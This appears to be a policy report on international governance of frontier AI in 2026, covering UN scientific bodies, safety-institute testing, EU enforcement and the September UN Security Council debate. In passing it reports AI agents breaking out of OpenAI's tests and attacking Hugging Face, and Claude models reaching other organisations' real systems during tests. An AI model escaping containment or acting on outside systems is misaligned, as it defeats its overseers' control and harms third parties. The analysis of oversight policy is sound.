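| Consensus on opportunities and risks | The International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel | None |
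| Safety research | Joint tests by national AI institutes, but no joint laboratory | None |
| Developing frontier AI | No global project; an EU competition to fund one large European model | None |
| Distributing access | Offers from individual governments and companies | None |
| Setting standards | Voluntary codes, and binding rules in the European Union | Only in the EU |
| Supporting implementation | UN talks and a Chinese proposal for a new organisation | None |
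| Monitoring compliance | No global body; the EU's AI Office for models on the European market | Only in the EU |
| Controlling inputs | National export controls, mainly American | Indirect, through the supply of chips |

### Two scientific assessments

Governments accepted assessment earliest and most widely. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads, reviews published research without recommending policies. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the second edition draws on 100 experts and is 220 pages long. It covers misuse under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Bengio told Transformer that some of its concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

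In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stimson Center, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*). The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Much like the IPCC, they synthesize existing research, in this case on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, in a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. This is close to the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues described. The Panel's mandate names neither misuse nor loss of control, and the Assembly excluded military AI from it. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

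Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. They and Secretary-General Guterres presented a preliminary report shortly before the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Guterres told governments "do not wait", Rudaw reported.

In September the Panel turned to loss of control. According to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, it published a brief on the agents that had broken out of OpenAI's tests and attacked Hugging Face, and warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The brief came out about ten weeks after the attack, far less time than an IPCC assessment takes. A brief on one incident takes much less work than a full assessment, but its speed weakens the objection that a UN body would always be too slow to follow AI.

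### Joint tests under a new name

National AI safety institutes launched an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

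In the network's first joint exercise, the institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with published weights, on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second exercise, early in 2025, they tested whether the safeguards of two other open models held up in ten languages, for instance when users asked for help with crimes. The third, in July 2025, covered agents, including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The institutes concentrated on how to run such tests rather than on how the models scored.

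These three exercises covered misuse and some kinds of unreliable behaviour, but not whether a model would resist its operators or try to escape a test. They also differed greatly from inspection, since the institutes could test open models without a company's permission.

Proposals that build on these institutes have had mixed results. Belfield wanted the institutes to share methods first and develop common standards later, and the network has begun sharing methods. Scholefield and colleagues wanted them to pause dangerous projects, which would require legal powers, a test of controllability, and members willing to act against their own companies. The network's new name suggests that its members see measurement as their common task.

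### Standards without a rule-maker

Most international standards for frontier AI are voluntary. The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers in October 2023, and companies can now report through the OECD on how they apply it. The code asks them to consider both misuse for weapons and cyberattacks and the safety risks of models that copy themselves or train other models. But no outsider checks the companies' reports. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024. Each party oversees its own companies and may exempt national security.

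The UN's Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where governments, companies, academics and civil society were to discuss how to regulate AI (Kawamori, 2026, UN News). The Assembly gave it a broad agenda that includes safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight, human rights and help for countries with little AI capacity. Like the Panel, it excludes military AI. It cannot adopt binding rules, and its mandate does not mention misuse or loss of control by name.

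China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably to be based in Shanghai. It said the organisation would align countries' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and help poorer countries build up their own AI. The proposal combines parts of two bodies that Ho and colleagues kept separate, the Governance Organization and the Collaborative. China's outline made no provision for inspectors, and it put more weight on access to AI than on misuse or safety.

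The United States prefers to set standards through its exports. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an American policy of spreading the country's chips, models and standards together until they become the global norm. In "Chips for Peace", O'Keefe also relied on the appeal of American technology but asked buyers to regulate frontier AI in return.

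### Who may inspect a developer

No global body has the power to inspect an AI developer. The UN Panel can review published research, the Dialogue can discuss it, and the institutes' network tests models that companies release or choose to share, but none of them can demand a model, enter a data centre or stop a project.

The EU is a partial exception. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only multinational body with real authority over developers. Since August 2026 it has had the power to enforce the AI Act against companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require access to do so, and fine the company. The code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance lists loss of control alongside cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

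Its outright bans, by contrast, all concern uses of AI, such as social scoring, and none limits a system's capabilities, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*.

The EU is also unusual among international bodies because its 27 members already share a market, a legislature and a court, and had regulated companies together for decades before AI. Its powers come from controlling access to the European market. A global inspectorate would have to get similar powers from governments that share none of those institutions.

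The most drastic intervention of 2026 was by a single national government. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Anthropic's two strongest models were offline worldwide for 18 days after a US government order in June. The US acted in a day and no other government had a say, whereas most international designs would require a treaty for such an intervention.

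Inspection is missing because inspectors lack permission, not because it is technically impossible. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

### The UN meetings of September 2026

France called a Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September because of the summer's incidents. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot says in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) that they involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it would be naive to think governments knew of every case. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

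The meeting was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and France justified it partly by pointing to misuse. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains the argument that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Governments have treated weapons and hostile acts as Council business for decades, but a company losing control of its own software is a less familiar subject there, so the misuse argument helped bring loss of control onto the agenda.

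The three best-known speakers asked for different things.

| Speaker | Threats named | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Loss of control, AI in the wrong hands, concentrated power | International standards, fast incident reporting, secure channels for sharing incidents |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Loss of control, misuse, biological weapons | A ban on using AI to build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, common standards for testing |
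| Yoshua Bengio, UN Panel | Agents that break their instructions and escape containment | Licensing of frontier AI |

*Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman told the Council "we could lose control of the future to AI". He also wanted incident reports to be "accurate and speedy" (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Amodei asked governments to "establish common standards" that would cover both loss of control and misuse. The proposed ban on AI-built biological weapons (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*, 2026) should be the easiest request to grant, because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits the weapons themselves. However, that convention has no inspectors, and a new ban would have the same weakness unless governments also granted Amodei's request on verification.

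Neither executive asked for an international inspectorate like the one OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023. Both promised to slow down on their own if they saw a threat, but ABC News noted that both companies released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace.

Bengio rejected the idea that competition forces the companies to hurry. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he told the ambassadors, according to Stanciuc. The call for licensing is a little awkward for the Panel, whose reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. A government that dislikes licensing could cite the call as a reason to distrust the Panel's science.

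On 22 September, the day before the Council met, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. ABC News also quotes him as saying that he would not "stifle growth of anything that's going to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". In the Council chamber, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios replied to the executives that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports.

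Other governments were more open. Barrot compared AI with the early atomic age and called for international regulation. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Aguirre notes that two days before the Council met, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Russia's deputy ambassador also wanted humans to keep control but said each state should decide on its own controls.

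China's position was less clear. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against countries forming cliques in technology and promoted open-source models. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Supporting oversight in principle commits China to little while the United States is blocking it. That support would be tested only if someone proposed inspectors for Chinese laboratories.

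That same week, after Trump and President Xi held a summit in Washington, their governments announced a narrower agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and the Chinese government called it an "AI" dialogue. The American name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The wording both governments published does not define an incident, so the channel could be used for a stolen model as well as for a runaway agent.

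### Will inspection follow assessment?

Barrot calls the Council meeting the first stage of an international effort to regulate that will take time but is irreversible. On this view, governments need a shared account of the danger before they will let anyone check their companies, and the Panel, the Dialogue and the incident channel are early steps. Belfield's plan follows the same order, from common tests to desk monitoring to auditors in data centres.

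The ozone treaties are the best precedent for this. In 1985 states agreed to little more than research and exchange of information, and two years later the Montreal Protocol bound them to cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals. But the climate regime shows that progress can be slower. Governments founded the IPCC in 1988, and nearly four decades later countries still report their own emissions, with outside experts reviewing the reports. Industry could develop substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals at a bearable cost, but AI developers have no proven safe substitute, so the slower climate path looks more likely for AI.

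The opposite view is that the leading states will refuse inspection altogether, and statements by American officials support it. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The administration had taken the same position at the UN in September 2025, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. That month, more than 200 prominent signatories called for red lines on AI. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* judged the call unlikely to change much, largely because of American opposition.

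US opposition matters more than a majority in the General Assembly, because most of the leading developers are American and the United States can veto any binding Security Council resolution. Russia, which also has a veto, wants national control too. A global inspectorate created through the UN therefore seems unachievable for now.

"Altogether" is probably too strong, though. The same administration that rejects global governance agreed with its main rival to exchange information about incidents. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" as out of step even with Xi. The United States also hosted the launch of the institutes' network in 2024, and a later administration could return to that approach. The present refusal is therefore a much better guide to the next few years than to the 2030s.

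Designs that need foreign inspectors in American laboratories, such as the authority OpenAI's founders proposed and MIRI's halt, have the least support in what governments have accepted since 2023. The US–China channel could build some initial trust for MIRI's plan, but telling a rival about an accident is a much smaller concession than letting its officials into a data centre. After Chernobyl, governments likewise agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents but not to accept mandatory international safety inspections.

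Governments are more likely to accept designs that leave inspection to national regulators. Amodei's proposed evaluators would need only a US law. Trager and colleagues' scheme could start with the EU and other willing countries, which could refuse models from places without adequate rules. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

Market access has the same weakness as tests before release, because it gives an EU regulator much less power over a model that an American company uses only internally.
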